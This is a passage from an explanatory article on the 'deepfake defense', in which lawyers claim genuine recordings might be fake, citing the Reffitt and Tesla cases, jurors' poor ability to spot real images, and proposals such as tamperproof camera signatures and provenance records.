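Lawyers have also tried what Goldstein and Lohn call the "deepfake defense". Guy Reffitt was charged with bringing a handgun to the January 2021 US Capitol riot, and his lawyer claimed that the prosecution's evidence was deepfaked. A jury convicted Reffitt in 2022. Tesla's lawyers argued that a court shouldn't use Elon Musk's past remarks about the safety of self-driving cars because the recordings could be deepfakes. This excuse can work without a direct lie, since the lawyers only had to claim that the recordings might be fake.

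Poor discernment supports this argument in one respect. If jurors could reliably recognise a genuine recording, a lawyer would gain nothing by suggesting it might be fake. Tan and colleagues' participants, ordinary adults like those who might sit on a jury, rejected more than a quarter of the real photographs in every category of evidence.

Jurors who can't recognise a genuine recording can't tell from the recording alone that a denial is false. They need other evidence, which trials usually have. Witnesses can describe the event, the person who made the recording can testify, and investigators can examine the original file. Goldstein and Lohn also recommend cameras that attach a tamperproof signature to each picture as they take it, because proving that a recording is genuine is more promising than trying to catch every fake. Detection software can't prove that a recording is genuine, because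 a program that finds nothing wrong may have missed a good fake, so someone can still deny a recording that passes the test.

The risk is greatest for evidence that nothing else corroborates, such as a phone recording of a private conversation with no other witness. High-volume disputes over refunds and insurance claims are similar, because the person deciding often has little more than a photograph and a short account. Tan and colleagues propose treating all visual evidence as open to challenge and combining trained reviewers, AI screening and records of where a file came from. This could catch more forgeries, but it could also make false denials easier unless challengers have to give some reason for doubting a picture.
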